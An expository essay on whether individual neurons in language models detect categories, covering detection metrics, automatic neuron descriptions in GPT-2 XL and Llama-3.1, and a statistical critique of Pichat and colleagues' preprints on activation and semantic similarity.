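Precision is the share of active cases that belong to the category, here 40/100 = 0.4. It tests the detector view's first claim, that the neuron is active only for birds. Recall is the share of the category that activates the neuron, here 40/50 = 0.8, and tests the second claim, that all birds activate it. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.53. Accuracy would be misleading because using the neuron to classify tokens gives 93 percent accuracy, while labeling every token "not bird" would give 95 percent.

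All these numbers depend on the threshold. If raising it to 2 leaves 25 birds and 5 other tokens, precision rises to 0.83 and recall falls to 0.5. The ROC curve covers every threshold by plotting recall against the share of non-members that activate the neuron. In the example, it passes through recall 0.5 at 0.5 percent of non-members and recall 0.8 at 6.3 percent. Joining these points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.88. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen bird has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other token, with ties counting as half. A neuron unrelated to birds would score about 0.5.

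The area under the curve does not reflect how rare a category is. Suppose the sample contained 9,500 other tokens instead of 950, with the same share of them above the lower threshold. Recall and the area would stay the same, but 600 non-birds would activate the neuron and precision would drop to 40/640, or 6 percent. Most categories in ordinary text are much rarer than one token in 20, so a neuron can have an excellent area under the curve even when nearly all the tokens that activate it are outside the category.

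In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations, and limited each probe to at most k neurons. With k = 1, a probe amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. They chose the neurons by first keeping those whose mean activations differed most between members and non-members of a category, then narrowing the selection. They tested over 100 properties, from parts of speech to people's occupations, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured F1 on data that the probes had not seen.

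The clearest cases that Gurnee and colleagues found are neurons that respond to the context of a text. One neuron is active almost only in French text. Another activates on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when the program is in Go. They also fixed such neurons at zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the smallest model, disabling one neuron raised the prediction error on French by 8 percent and hardly affected other languages. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the model uses the neuron's output to process French. In the largest model, the same intervention raised the error by only 0.2 percent, perhaps because other neurons among its roughly 524,000 have much the same function.

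Other neurons seem to detect a category close to the labelled one but not identical to it. A neuron in the largest model activates on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles that modify nouns, so its recall is high and its precision low. Another activates on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones, so its precision is high and its recall low. Several neurons that distinguished the names of athletes responded to whole sports, while the one for hockey players looked more like a neuron for Canada. A poor fit with a human category can therefore mean that the neuron detects something slightly different. But low precision could equally mean that the neuron is polysemantic, and F1 alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

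A good fit can also mislead if the non-members are badly chosen. If politicians are compared only with random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare among random tokens to affect the score. Neurons for pairs of words such as "social security" were nearly perfect at distinguishing the pair from the same words appearing separately, but across a larger body of text they also activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

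Labelled data can also test written descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats each of OpenAI's descriptions as a claim that the neuron activates on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others. Among the 0.6 percent of neurons with the highest explanation scores, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of the activations they predicted did not occur. Part of the gap between the high scores and this precision may come from the explanation score itself, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, considers biased towards recall.

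### Descriptions of neurons in newer models

OpenAI's results are for a 2019 model and a 2023 method, both now out of date. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. They kept OpenAI's basic procedure but marked the strongly activating tokens in the text instead of listing a number for every token. They also generated 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one with the highest score. They trained a small model specifically to predict activations from descriptions, which made it cheap to score so many candidates. The procedure cost about five cents per neuron.

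Unlike GPT-2's neurons, Llama's can have strongly negative activations as well as strongly positive ones, because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. Choi and colleagues therefore described the positive and negative ends separately. One neuron has its most positive activations on texts that mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra and its most negative ones on texts about the Pacific Northwest. For such neurons, "strong activation" has to include both ends.

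On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. The expert could revise each description after seeing its score but tried only about three per neuron, compared with 25 for the automatic method, so the comparison partly reflects the number of attempts. Scores declined from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. In some layers they formed two clusters, one low and one high, which suggests that those layers contain both neurons that are easy to describe and neurons that are not.

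In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues report a result that gives more reason for scepticism. They had a language model summarize what activates a neuron and then predict, for new texts, only whether the neuron would be active. They repeated this for networks with random weights, and for a variant that counted a neuron as active only when it was among the ten most active in its layer. The table gives the average scores for one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and the scores are not comparable with the correlations above.

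| Neurons | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, all activations | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Trained model, ten most active neurons only | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The trained neurons scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty Ye and colleagues report. Random neurons probably do so well because even a random weighted sum is largest for certain tokens, and a language model can list those tokens. So a description that predicts activations well does not by itself show that training gave the neuron a category. The ten most active neurons scored higher, which gives some support to the view that strong activations in particular are meaningful, but Ye and colleagues did not also limit the random networks to their ten most active neurons.

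One of the researchers also judged 50 neurons from Gemma's middle layer by hand, using the ten texts that activated each most strongly. Eight neurons responded to a concept, six to a surface pattern such as a particular word, and 36 to nothing recognizable. Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns for every neuron, but the two studies used different models and different tests. Geva and colleagues asked whether any pattern recurred in three of 25 texts, while Ye and colleagues asked whether the texts as a whole showed a clear pattern. A neuron with four unrelated patterns could pass the first test and fail the second.

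If neurons often respond to several things, a description based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly will tend to be incomplete. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, avoid this by starting from a neuron's weights instead of its activations. Their method, ROTATE, searches for directions close to the neuron's weight vector that favour a small set of tokens and have little effect on the rest. A language model describes each direction from its top tokens and example texts, and ROTATE merges the descriptions. In direct comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the merged descriptions won two to three times as often as Transluce's, which are optimized on the inputs with the strongest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) likewise splits a neuron's description into several separate conditions.

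Avrahamy and colleagues also tested the descriptions of single directions on new texts. For each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that matched it and 40 that did not, and the description passed if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the matching texts. In layer 18 of Llama, 71 percent passed, compared with 25 percent for a random baseline. In the two Gemma layers, 46 and 47 percent passed, compared with 17 and 24 percent for the baseline. The requirement is modest, since the matching texts only need higher activations on average. But the test does address the second claim of the detector view, because it starts from texts that have a property and checks whether the neuron responds.

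### Whether low scores refute the view

An average explanation score of 0.15 looks like strong evidence against the detector view. If neurons marked describable categories, descriptions of those categories should predict when the neurons are active, but for most neurons in GPT-2 XL the descriptions barely predicted activity.

The usual reply is that the score depends on how orderly the neuron is, how good the description is, and how well the predicting model applies it. If any one is poor, the score will be low. A neuron could respond to exactly one concept and still get a score near zero because GPT-4 described the wrong one.

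Choi and colleagues found that different descriptions of the same neuron can receive very different scores. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, they generated five descriptions from its strongly activating excerpts. The description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. Another named capital letters, especially "A" and "B", and scored 0.28. The highest-scoring description listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron and its activations were the same each time, so a researcher with only the first description would have wrongly concluded that the neuron had no category.

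The score also depends on the model that predicts the activations. When Choi and colleagues replaced their specially trained predictor with a general language model prompted using OpenAI's method, the average score fell from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same automatic descriptions and from 0.55 to 0.34 for the human ones. The 0.38 figure is therefore fairer to compare with OpenAI's 0.151, although the two studies still describe different models and use different texts. A problem with the 0.61 figure is that, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, a predictor trained on such descriptions may learn associations between wording and activation that no human reader would see.

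OpenAI's own experiments also indicate that the low average score in 2023 was partly due to the method. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after considering possible counterexamples, and when a more capable model wrote them. People still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

But if every low score could be blamed on the description, no score would ever count against the view. This explanation also becomes less convincing as the methods improve and many neurons still lack a good description. When Choi and colleagues generated more candidate descriptions, the average score of the best one kept rising, but the gains diminished quickly, so more attempts of the same kind are unlikely to eliminate the low scores.

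A better check would use neurons whose category is known. To test its explainer, OpenAI built neuron puzzles, which are artificial cases with a known correct description. Scoring those descriptions would show how much the predicting model's own errors lower the score. If the effect is small, low scores for real neurons must come from the descriptions or the neurons. Labelled categories offer another check that requires neither a written description nor a predictor, but someone has to guess the right category first. A list of semantic categories would not have helped with the neuron in Llama's last layer, because its best description concerns spelling, and "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" have no meaning in common.

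## The view that meanings converge only among the strongest activations

A neuron's strongest activations often look more orderly than its weaker ones. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored worse when GPT-4 also saw excerpts with weaker activations. Pichat and colleagues cite a similar observation by Bricken and colleagues (2023), that many neurons seem to respond to one thing when one looks only at their top tokens, but to several when one includes tokens with weaker activations. So activation might follow meaning only near the top of a neuron's range.

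Pichat and colleagues developed this view in two preprints on the same data. *Neuropsychology of AI* (October 2024) concluded that closeness in activation tends to be independent of closeness in meaning. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (November 2024) reported that tokens next to each other in the activation ranking become more similar in meaning towards the top, a pattern it calls categorical convergence.

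The October conclusion is about activation proximity, meaning whether tokens with similar activations are more alike in meaning than tokens with different ones. The November conclusion is about activation level, meaning whether strongly activating tokens are more alike than weakly activating ones. Suppose a neuron activates at around 3 for birds and around 2 for days of the week, and the birds are as alike as the days are. Tokens with similar activations then have similar meanings, but similarity doesn't rise with activation, so evidence about level can't settle the question about proximity.

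### How the preprints compare tokens

In both preprints, Pichat and colleagues computed the cosine between each core token and the next one in the activation ranking. This gives nearly 1.3 million pairs over the 12,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL's first two layers, numbered 0 and 1.

They chose 100 core tokens per neuron because they thought the few with the highest activations would cover only a narrow part of the neuron's category. They also expected tokens with a high mean activation to depend less on context, and acknowledged that ignoring context limits the approach.

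The cosine similarities come from GPT-2 XL's input embeddings and, as a check, from three external models, gte-large-en-v1.5, mxbai-embed-large-v1 and UAE-Large-V1. Most of the statistical analyses start with a test or comparison within each neuron, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the share of neurons with a given result differs from an expected share.

### Neighbours with equal activations

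Pichat and colleagues reasoned that if tokens with closer activations were also closer in meaning, tokens next to each other in the ranking should have high cosine similarity, and those with nearly equal activations should have the highest. They counted two activations as equal if they matched to about two decimal places.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, all neighbouring pairs | 0.38 | 0.42 |
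| Mean cosine, neighbours with equal activations | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| Pairs with equal activations, per neuron | 47 | 35 |
| Lowest cosine in a neuron, on average | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Highest cosine in a neuron, on average | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Neighbours with equal activations were no more similar than neighbours in general, and the cosine similarities ranged from very low to very high in nearly every neuron.

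Neuron 113 in layer 1, for example, gives "tobacco" a mean activation of 2.00 and "Croatia" 2.01. "Denmark", "vanilla" and "Switzerland" are all at about 2.25, and "whiskey" is next to "Tobacco" at 2.15. Most of the tokens in the neuron's equal-activation pairs belong to one of two groups, one of alcohol, tobacco and sweet things and the other of mostly European places. The neuron clearly doesn't respond to tokens at random, but a token's activation doesn't indicate which group it belongs to. Activations can even differ more between two spellings of a word than between unrelated words. The capitalized "Vanilla" is at 1.81, much further from "vanilla" than "Switzerland" is.

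Examples like these show that two tokens can have the same activation in a neuron without being similar in meaning. Pichat and colleagues also say that their results tend towards independence between closeness in activation and closeness in meaning. To support this, they would need to show that tokens with close activations are no more similar in meaning than tokens with distant ones, and their tests don't show that.

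### Problems with the tests of independence

Pichat and colleagues call averages of 0.38 and 0.42 low because they are below the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and they report that significantly many neurons have an average below 0.5. But the preprints give no chance baseline, and without one a cosine of 0.5 has no special meaning. With gte-large-en-v1.5, the same pairs in layer 0 have a mean cosine of 0.57, so by the same reasoning they would count as similar.

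Pichat and colleagues also count especially low cosines, which they interpret as breaks in meaning between neighbours. They define a cosine as low if it lies in the bottom tenth of the range between that neuron's lowest and highest cosines. About 5 percent of pairs in each layer meet this definition. They compare this with an expected 1 percent, reasoning that low cosines should be almost absent if pairs with close activations were also similar in meaning.

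By this definition, every neuron has at least one low cosine, because its minimum always counts. One pair in 99 is about 1 percent, so a neuron can match the expected share only if no other pair comes near the minimum. The definition also takes no account of how similar the tokens are. If a neuron's 99 cosines were spread evenly between 0.90 and 0.95, every pair would be nearly synonymous, yet ten would count as low. The reported chi-squared values, 1,064 and 1,125, match a calculation that treats the result as 5 percent of 6,400 neurons, but the result is the average percentage of pairs within a neuron.

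Pichat and colleagues also looked for low outliers, cosines unusually far below the rest of a neuron's distribution. Using the interquartile range, they found an average of 0.15 per neuron and conceded that such breaks are marginal. With the usual cut-off of 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile, 99 values from a normal distribution would contain about 0.35 low outliers on average. Low outliers are therefore rarer in these neurons than in a normal distribution, which does not support the idea of sharp breaks.

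Some of the reported breaks may come from how the tokenizer splits words. Neuron 16 in layer 0 has ten low outliers, including "Gets" next to "overwhel", "convin" next to "begins" and "delet" next to "listens". In all ten pairs, one token is a fragment and the other is a whole verb in the third person. Most of the fragments begin verbs, so a reader could easily see both tokens as belonging to one grammatical category. The low cosines may only reflect that GPT-2 XL embeds fragments differently from whole words.

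Pichat and colleagues used two tests on the pairs with equal activations. In one, they subtracted each pair's cosine from the highest cosine in the neuron and checked whether the difference exceeded the first quartile of the neuron's cosines. It did in about 80 percent of neurons with GPT-2 XL's embeddings, but in only 3 to 22 percent with the external models.

This disagreement arises because the test depends on the zero point of the cosine scale, which has nothing to do with how activation and meaning are related. In layer 0, a typical difference with GPT-2 XL's embeddings is 0.82 − 0.375 = 0.445, well above the first quartile of 0.27. With gte-large-en-v1.5, it is 0.88 − 0.57 = 0.31, well below the first quartile of 0.52. Adding 0.2 to every GPT-2 cosine would leave the difference at 0.445 but raise the quartile to 0.47, and the typical neuron would go from passing to failing.

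The pairs with the highest cosine are also too strict a standard, because they are often variants of one word. Pichat and colleagues list the most similar pair for each of eight neurons. Four of these pairs are two spellings of the same word, such as " Casino" and " casino", and a fifth is " listened" and " listen". Tokens with equal activations could be closely related in meaning and still have a much lower cosine.

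The remaining test compares the mean cosine of the equal-activation pairs with the third quartile of all the neuron's cosines. With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, the mean was lower in every neuron, and significantly lower in 99.7 percent of the neurons in layer 0 and 95.7 percent in layer 1. But the test would give the same result if activation had no connection with similarity, or even a moderately positive one, because the mean of almost any large group of pairs would fall below the third quartile. In layer 0, cosines within a neuron have a mean of 0.38, a standard deviation of 0.16 and a third quartile of 0.48. The mean of 47 pairs chosen at random would have a standard error of about 0.023, so it would typically lie more than four standard errors below the third quartile.

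### Why neighbours cannot show whether proximity matters

The most informative result in the October preprint is the comparison of equal-activation pairs with all neighbouring pairs. It shows no advantage for equal activations, and it doesn't depend on an arbitrary threshold.

However, neighbouring tokens with unequal activations also differ very little in activation. A 2025 follow-up by the same group reports activations at both ends of the ranking for 614 neurons in layer 1. The ten weakest core tokens average 1.38 and the ten strongest 3.02, so the activation changes by only about 0.02 per step in the ranking on average. Comparing neighbours with equal activations to neighbours in general therefore mostly means comparing a gap of nearly 0 with one of a few hundredths. Even a neuron whose activations closely followed meaning might show no difference between the two groups.

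The October results include only neighbours in the ranking, so they don't show whether proximity affects cosine similarity. If tokens 50 places apart had the same mean cosine in layer 0 as neighbours do, 0.38, proximity would have no visible effect, whereas a mean of 0.25 would indicate a large one.

The comparison is also confounded with activation level. Weaker core tokens have activations that are closer together, so most pairs with equal activations come from the lower part of the ranking. In neuron 0 of layer 1, about two-thirds of the 40 equal-activation pairs lie between 0.51 and 0.63, and the rest are scattered up to 1.2. If strongly activating tokens are more similar for any reason, equal-activation pairs will have slightly lower cosines than neighbours in general, even if equal activation makes no difference. This could explain why their average cosines were slightly lower in both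 layers. A fair test would compare pairs with small and large activation gaps at the same average activation.

### How similarity changes with activation

In the November preprint, Pichat and colleagues ranked the pairs in each neuron from the weakest to the strongest activation, then averaged the cosine similarities at each rank over all the neurons in a layer. Average similarity rises slowly up to about rank 40, faster up to about rank 80, and fastest after that. It peaks at 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1.

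The 21 pairs with the weakest activations in each neuron were also compared with the 21 pairs with the strongest. The last column of the table gives the difference divided by the average standard deviation of cosines within a neuron, because cosines from different embedding models fall in very different parts of the scale.

| Layer | Embeddings | Weakest 21 pairs | Strongest 21 pairs | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
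|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-2 XL | 0.364 | 0.417 | 0.053 | 0.3 |
| 0 | gte-large | 0.561 | 0.596 | 0.035 | 0.4 |
| 0 | mxbai-large | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.031 | 0.4 |
| 0 | UAE-Large | 0.516 | 0.548 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| 1 | GPT-2 XL | 0.393 | 0.459 | 0.066 | 0.4 |
| 1 | gte-large | 0.576 | 0.619 | 0.043 | 0.5 |
| 1 | mxbai-large | 0.544 | 0.588 | 0.044 | 0.5 |
| 1 | UAE-Large | 0.530 | 0.574 | 0.044 | 0.5 |

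Pichat and colleagues describe the differences as more pronounced with GPT-2 XL's embeddings, which is true of the raw cosines. Relative to the spread, though, the rise is at least as large with the external models, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-2 XL's embedding space.

With GPT-2 XL's embeddings, the strongest pairs had the higher average similarity in 76 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 82 percent in layer 1. If activation level and similarity were unrelated, this would happen in about half of the neurons. The chi-squared test assumes that the neurons are independent, which they are not, since they share a vocabulary and a set of embeddings. But the imbalance is large enough that this hardly matters. Even if the 6,400 neurons were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, 76 percent would be about five standard errors above 50.

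When each neuron was tested separately, the difference was significant for only 30 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 37 percent in layer 1. The remaining neurons may still show an effect, because with only 21 pairs on each side, a test would detect a difference of the average size in layer 0 only about one time in six. The tests also assume that the pairs are independent, but successive pairs share a token, so the true rate of false positives may be higher than 5 percent.

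In two other analyses, cosine also tended to rise with activation. A straight line fitted to cosine and activation sloped upwards in 80 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 85 percent in layer 1. The mean Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking of pairs by activation with their ranking by cosine, was 0.10 in layer 0 and 0.13 in layer 1. The correlation was positive in 74 percent of neurons in layer 0 and 81 percent in layer 1, and significant in 33 and 40 percent.

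### A weak trend that looks strong on a graph

A correlation of 0.10 is small. Cliff's delta, another measure of the effect, is based on how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. Its average size was 0.17 in layer 0 and 0.21 in layer 1, which means that a randomly chosen strong pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen weak pair from the same neuron about 59 or 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

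The relationship looks much stronger in the graphs than it does in single neurons, because averaging over thousands of neurons removes almost all of the scatter. Suppose similarity rises steadily by 0.06 from the weakest pair to the strongest, and individual pairs vary around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.16. In a single neuron, the correlation between rank and similarity would be about 0.11. After averaging over 6,400 neurons, the scatter at each rank would shrink to 0.002 and the correlation would be about 0.99. A smooth curve for the whole layer is therefore compatible with a very weak relationship in each neuron, and the claim that activation expresses category membership is about single neurons.

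The rise could also come from a small number of pairs. Replacing one ordinary pair with a cosine of 0.4 by two spellings of the same word with a cosine of 0.9 raises the mean of 21 pairs by 0.024. Two or three more spelling variants among the strongest pairs than among the weakest would produce the whole difference. The agreement between embedding models doesn't rule this out, because the external models also give such pairs very high cosines. In the two neurons for which Pichat and colleagues print full figures, the highest cosine is exactly 1 in all three external models, presumably because those models ignore capital letters and spaces.

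### Whether the convergence is confined to the top

The averages give some support to the idea that similarity rises mainly among the strongest activations. The 57 pairs ranked between the weakest 21 and the strongest 21 average about 0.375 in layer 0 and 0.41 in layer 1, as calculated from the overall mean and the means of those two groups. Similarity increases by only 0.01 to 0.015 from the weakest group to the middle, but by 0.04 to 0.05 from the middle to the strongest group.

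The evidence from the number of low cosines in each quarter of the activation range is more mixed. "Low" is defined as in the October preprint, but the definition is less of a problem here because the comparison is between parts of the same neuron's activation range.

| Share of all low cosines | Weakest quarter | Second | Third | Strongest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
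| Layer 1 | 29.4% | 27.4% | 23.5% | 19.7% |

The results fit better with the view that meanings converge mainly, rather than only, among the strongest activations. In layer 0, low cosines become clearly rarer only in the upper half of activations, while in layer 1 they decline from the weakest activations upward. In both layers, the strongest quarter still contains nearly a fifth of the low cosines, so dissimilar neighbours remain common there.

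Pichat and colleagues suggest that an exponential curve would describe the relationship between activation and similarity better than a straight line, based on the shape of their graphs. But the graphs plot similarity against rank, and activation rises faster near the top of the ranking, so similarity could increase by the same amount for each unit of activation and still appear to accelerate. To decide between the two, one would have to fit both using the activations instead of the ranks, and compare how well they predict the cosines of tokens left out of the fit.

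The set of core tokens also limits the conclusion. All 100 have activations among the highest of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so "weak" here means weaker than the other core tokens. Pichat and colleagues expect a much stronger contrast with tokens outside the set, which is plausible, but the preprints contain no measurements of it. The evidence so far supports only a slight average increase in similarity within the top 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, in the first two layers of one model.

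### Follow-up studies

No other group appears to have replicated these findings. The closest studies are by the same researchers and use the same activation data and the same two layers, so any peculiarity of the data or layers would affect those studies too. The effects were somewhat larger in layer 1 than in layer 0, but two layers are too few to predict what happens in the other 46.

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, measured similarity without using neighbours. For each of 614 neurons in layer 1, they grouped the core tokens it shares with strongly connected neurons in layer 0. They computed each core token's mean cosine similarity with the tokens in these groups. The average was 0.427 for the ten most strongly activated tokens and 0.399 for the ten weakest. As expected, the strongest tokens averaged higher in 78 percent of neurons, and the difference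 was significant in 23 percent, much as in the November preprint.

This measure could inflate the difference of 0.027 because a token's average includes its cosine with itself, which is always 1, whenever the token belongs to the group. In a group of ten where the other nine tokens have a cosine of 0.4 with it, this raises the average from 0.40 to 0.46. Strongly activating tokens are likely to belong to these groups more often, given how the groups are formed. If they do, part of the difference comes from comparing tokens with themselves.

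Pichat and colleagues also averaged 612 neurons into one "mean neuron" and report rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.85 between its activation and similarity. These values are far above the 0.10 and 0.13 of the earlier preprint, mostly because of the averaging rather than a closer relationship in individual neurons.

In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, the follow-up most relevant to activation proximity, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) divided each neuron's 100 core tokens into five clusters of similar embeddings and tested whether the clusters differed in activation. If tokens with similar meanings have similar activations, some clusters should have higher activations than others. Unlike the comparison of neighbours, this test uses tokens from the whole ranking.

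The differences were significant in 21 percent of the 2,194 neurons tested in layer 0 and in 31 percent of the 2,192 tested in layer 1. When a GPT-4 model sorted the tokens into clusters instead, the figures were 18 and 30 percent. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent.

The effect sizes call for more caution, because ranking clusters by their mean activation makes some difference between the lowest and highest inevitable. Pichat and colleagues ranked each neuron's clusters this way and found that the lowest and highest differed by an average of 0.8 standard deviations in layer 0 and 1.0 in layer 1. If 100 tokens were divided at random into five clusters of 20, the lowest and highest would still differ by about 0.5 standard deviations on average, and by more if the clusters were of unequal size.

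The share of significant neurons doesn't have this problem, because the test doesn't use the order of the clusters. It could still be too high if spelling variants, which tend to have similar activations, often end up in the same cluster. The sample also included only neurons in which every cluster had at least six tokens, about a third of each layer. With these reservations, the result counts against the October conclusion that proximity and similarity are independent. In some neurons, tokens with related meanings seem to have similar activations, though in most of those tested the difference was too small to detect.

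## Why similarity might rise with activation

In the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, the strongest core tokens are slightly more alike than the weakest, by 0.053 to 0.066 in cosine similarity. Pichat and colleagues attribute this to how a neuron builds its category from smaller ones. A simpler possibility is that any weighted sum produces some rise in similarity, even in a neuron that has no category.

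### Sub-categories from the layer before

According to the first explanation, a layer-1 neuron combines sub-categories from the layer-0 neurons most strongly connected to it. A token with a moderately high activation belongs to only one of these sub-categories, and the token next to it in the activation ranking may belong to another, so the two can have little in common. A token with a very high activation belongs to several sub-categories at once. Few meanings fit several, so these tokens should be more alike.

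*How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2024) illustrates this with one neuron whose core tokens are weapons and another whose core tokens are kitchen utensils. Suppose both feed into the same layer-1 neuron, with connection weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The activations in the table are invented.

| Token | Weapons neuron | Utensils neuron | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| grenade | 3.0 | 0 | 1.50 |
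| spatula | 0 | 3.5 | 1.40 |
| cleaver | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.20 |
| knife | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

"Grenade" and "spatula" get nearly the same total although they are unrelated. "Cleaver" and "knife" get higher totals because each is both a weapon and a utensil, and they are also similar to each other.

Pichat and colleagues name three factors that determine a token's activation, all of which appear in this table. Input activation, which they call categorical priming, is how strongly the token activates a preceding neuron. If "grenade" had 4.0 in the weapons neuron, its total would rise to 2.0. The connection weight, which they call categorical attention (unrelated to the model's attention blocks), determines how much that activation contributes to the total. Summation, or categorical phasing, adds the contributions together, which is why "knife" has a higher total than "grenade" despite a lower activation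 in the weapons neuron.

*The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) explains that connection weights and summation have opposite effects on how varied the tokens in a neuron's category are. Strong connections to different preceding neurons bring in different kinds of token. In one example, one preceding neuron contributes "manager", another the football managers "Wenger", "Klopp" and "Mourinho", and another "ID", which has no evident link to the rest. Summation favours the tokens that the preceding neurons have in common. Together, these effects would account for the mixture of tokens at moderate activations and their convergence at the highest activations.

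### Evidence for the three factors

Pichat and colleagues tested the factors on all 6,400 neurons in layer 1, using the ten layer-0 neurons with the highest connection weights to each. A core token's activation rank correlated at 0.94 with its total activation in those ten neurons, and at 0.999 with the summed connection weights of the neurons that also had it as a core token. The number of preceding neurons that shared a token had an average correlation of 0.976 with activation.

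These numbers are less decisive than they look. The first two appear to come from values averaged over all neurons at each rank, and the relationship is weaker in the single neurons that Pichat and colleagues plot. The three factors also overlap. A token shared by five preceding neurons has five weights and five activations in its sums, while one shared by two has only two of each, so the sums would rise with the number of neurons even if all the weights were equal. Pichat and colleagues suspect such an overlap themselves, and treat a regression that combines the factors as only illustrative.

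They report the 0.976 as an average over single neurons, which is hard to reconcile with the data. The number of preceding neurons that share a token is a whole number from 0 to 10, so many of a neuron's 100 core tokens must be tied. If just half of them had the same number, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.94, even if the order were otherwise perfect. The calculation probably averaged tokens with the same number before correlating them.

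Larger inputs with positive weights must raise a sum, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the strongest tokens are similar in meaning. If "grenade" had an activation of 6 in the weapons neuron, its total would be 3.0, the highest in the table, although it belongs to only one sub-category. Tokens that share several sub-categories can still differ in meaning. Pichat and colleagues list "mortar" with both the weapons and the utensils, but it belongs to the two groups in unrelated senses.

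The account also leaves out much of what a layer-1 neuron receives. Preceding neurons affect it indirectly, by each adding a multiple of their output vector to the token's vector x. The connection weight measures how well a preceding neuron's output vector matches the layer-1 neuron's input weights. OpenAI defines it as their dot product after scaling each dimension. But x also contains the token's embedding and whatever the attention blocks have added. OpenAI's data includes a separate set of weights between tokens and neurons for the embedding's contribution. Ten of the 6,400 preceding neurons may therefore explain only a small part of the activation.

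### The test on 614 neurons

Pichat and colleagues tested the sub-category account in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*. They treated each group of core tokens that a layer-1 neuron shares with a strongly connected layer-0 neuron as a cluster representing one sub-category. They measured a token's closeness to a cluster by its mean cosine similarity with the cluster's tokens, then averaged this over all the neuron's clusters to get the token's overall score. They tested only the 614 neurons, less than a tenth of the layer, that had at least three clusters of six or more tokens and at least 40 different tokens in their clusters.

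The ten strongest core tokens scored only slightly higher than the ten weakest, 0.427 against 0.399. The reported effect size means that a randomly chosen strong token is closer to the clusters than a randomly chosen weak one about 62 percent of the time. With ten tokens in each group, a test would usually miss an effect this small, which may be why the difference was significant in fewer than a quarter of the neurons.

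Pichat and colleagues define closeness as the mean cosine with "all tokens" in a cluster and don't mention leaving out the token itself, so self-comparison may account for part of the difference. The size of this error depends on how many of the places in the clusters the strongest and weakest tokens occupy. If a token's cosine with the other members is about 0.4, including itself adds 0.6/m to its closeness to a cluster of m tokens. A group of ten tokens that fills a share s of the cluster has s · m members in it, so the group's average rises by

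(s · m) × (0.6/m) / 10 = 0.06 · s

The error does not depend on the size of the cluster. If the ten strongest tokens filled 20 percent of the places and the ten weakest 5 percent, the error would be 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.009, or a third of the reported difference. For this error to account for the whole difference, the ten strongest tokens would have to fill at least 46 percent of the places. The summation factor implies that strong tokens belong to more clusters, but they seem unlikely to fill that many places. Self-comparison therefore probably explains only part of the result.

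A more basic problem is that the score averages a token's closeness over all clusters, which can hide whether the token belongs to one sub-category or several, the distinction the account is about. A token with closeness values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 has the same score as one with 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, but only the first is equally close to all three clusters. Each token's second-highest closeness would be more informative, because it should be low for a token that belongs to only one sub-category.

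Some embeddings have a larger shared component than others and are therefore closer to nearly all other embeddings. The strongest tokens might have such embeddings, which would also explain their higher scores. Pichat and colleagues could check this by replacing each cluster with a random group of core tokens of the same size. If similarity to the random groups rose just as much with activation, the result would not be evidence for sub-categories.

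### Correlations on an averaged neuron

Pichat and colleagues calculated their rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.85 between activation and closeness on a "mean neuron", averaged from 612 neurons with exactly three clusters each. Each correlation is a Kendall coefficient for one cluster. The coefficient is the share of token pairs that have the same order on both measures, minus the share that have opposite orders. A value of 0.8 means that the order agrees for 90 percent of pairs, which would be a very strong relationship in a single neuron.

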